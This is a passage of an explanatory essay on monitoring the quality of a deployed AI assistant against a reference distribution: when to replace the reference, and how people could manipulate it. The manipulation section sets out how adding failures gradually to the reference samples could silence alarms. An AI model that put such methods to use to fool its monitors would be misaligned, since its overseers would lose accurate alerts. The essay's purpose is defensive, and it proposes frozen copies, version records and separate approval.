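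Recording which type of server produced each response would help much more. Sampling 400 responses a day over the 24 days before the traffic change would collect about 77 from the wrong servers. About 38 of those would fail, when only three should. The company could find the fault within days by comparing server types, but only if it had recorded them and thought to compare them.

Anthropic's remedies included evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and continuous evaluation on production systems. But more sensitive evaluations don't determine which differences are acceptable. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to make it faster. The company's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence on most tasks, which it considered an acceptable tradeoff. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the decision about a month later. The evaluations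 had detected the change, but the company had set its tolerance too high.

### When to replace the reference

Some investigations show that the reference needs replacing, either because the company has approved a new version of the system or because the system's use has changed in a way that is lasting and understood. Arize's *What Is Reference Distribution?*, a glossary page from a monitoring software vendor, gives similar grounds and adds scheduled updates. It also lists refreshing the reference to silence alerts as a failure mode. This is advice rather than the result of a study, but it makes sense because a company that replaces the reference before explaining an alarm may make a fault part of the new definition of normal.

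The company should change only the part of the reference that the evidence shows to be out of date. Suppose the share of easy requests has fallen permanently to 40%, and an update has raised the failure rate from 2% to 3% on easy requests and from 12% to 14% on the rest. If the company takes last month's overall failure rate as its new reference, it will accept 9.6% as normal, including the 1.6 points that come from the update. If it updates the prompt mix but keeps the old failure rates, the reference becomes 8%, and the deterioration remains visible.

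Repeatedly replacing the reference can hide a gradual change, just as a rolling window can, even if each replacement looks reasonable. If the failure rate starts at 4% and rises by one point a quarter, and the company refreshes the reference every time, 8% will count as normal after a year.

### Manipulating the reference data

Someone may also want the reference to be wrong. A supplier who pays a penalty for each alarm would benefit from a higher reference, and so would a manager whose team has to investigate the alarms. Neither would have to alter much data, since replacing 250 of the 12,000 responses in the reference sample with failures raises the estimated failure rate from 4% to 6%. With a 6% reference, as before, the chart raises no alarm on most days when the failure rate has doubled.

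Gradual manipulation is harder to notice. Suppose the company draws a new reference sample of 12,000 responses every month, and someone adds 20 failures to the first sample, 40 to the second, and so on. Each new sample raises the reference failure rate by 0.17 percentage points, slightly less than the estimate's standard error of 0.18, so no single increase looks suspicious. After a year the reference rate is 6%. If the company draws its reference sample from ordinary traffic, an outsider could do the same by sending the assistant more and more requests it is likely to fail. Limiting how many responses in the sample can come from any one customer would make this harder.

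The best protection is a frozen copy of the original reference. The company should compare each proposed reference with both that copy and the current reference. In the example, the manipulated reference differs from the original by about seven standard errors after a year. Someone should have to explain such a difference, though there may be a good reason for it.

The company also needs a record of every version of the reference. Arize recommends storing the sample size, the dates, the model version and a hash, a short code that shows whether anyone has altered the data. For the assistant, the record should include the grader version, the prompt mix, and any days that staff removed and why. Without this record, nobody can later tell whether the alarms stopped because the assistant improved or because the reference changed.

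The person who responds to alarms shouldn't be the one who approves a new reference, because a looser one makes their job easier. The approver should see the evidence for the change and a test of the new reference on past faults. If the new reference would have missed a fault that the old one caught, the approver should ask for narrower limits or a conditional reference before agreeing to the change.
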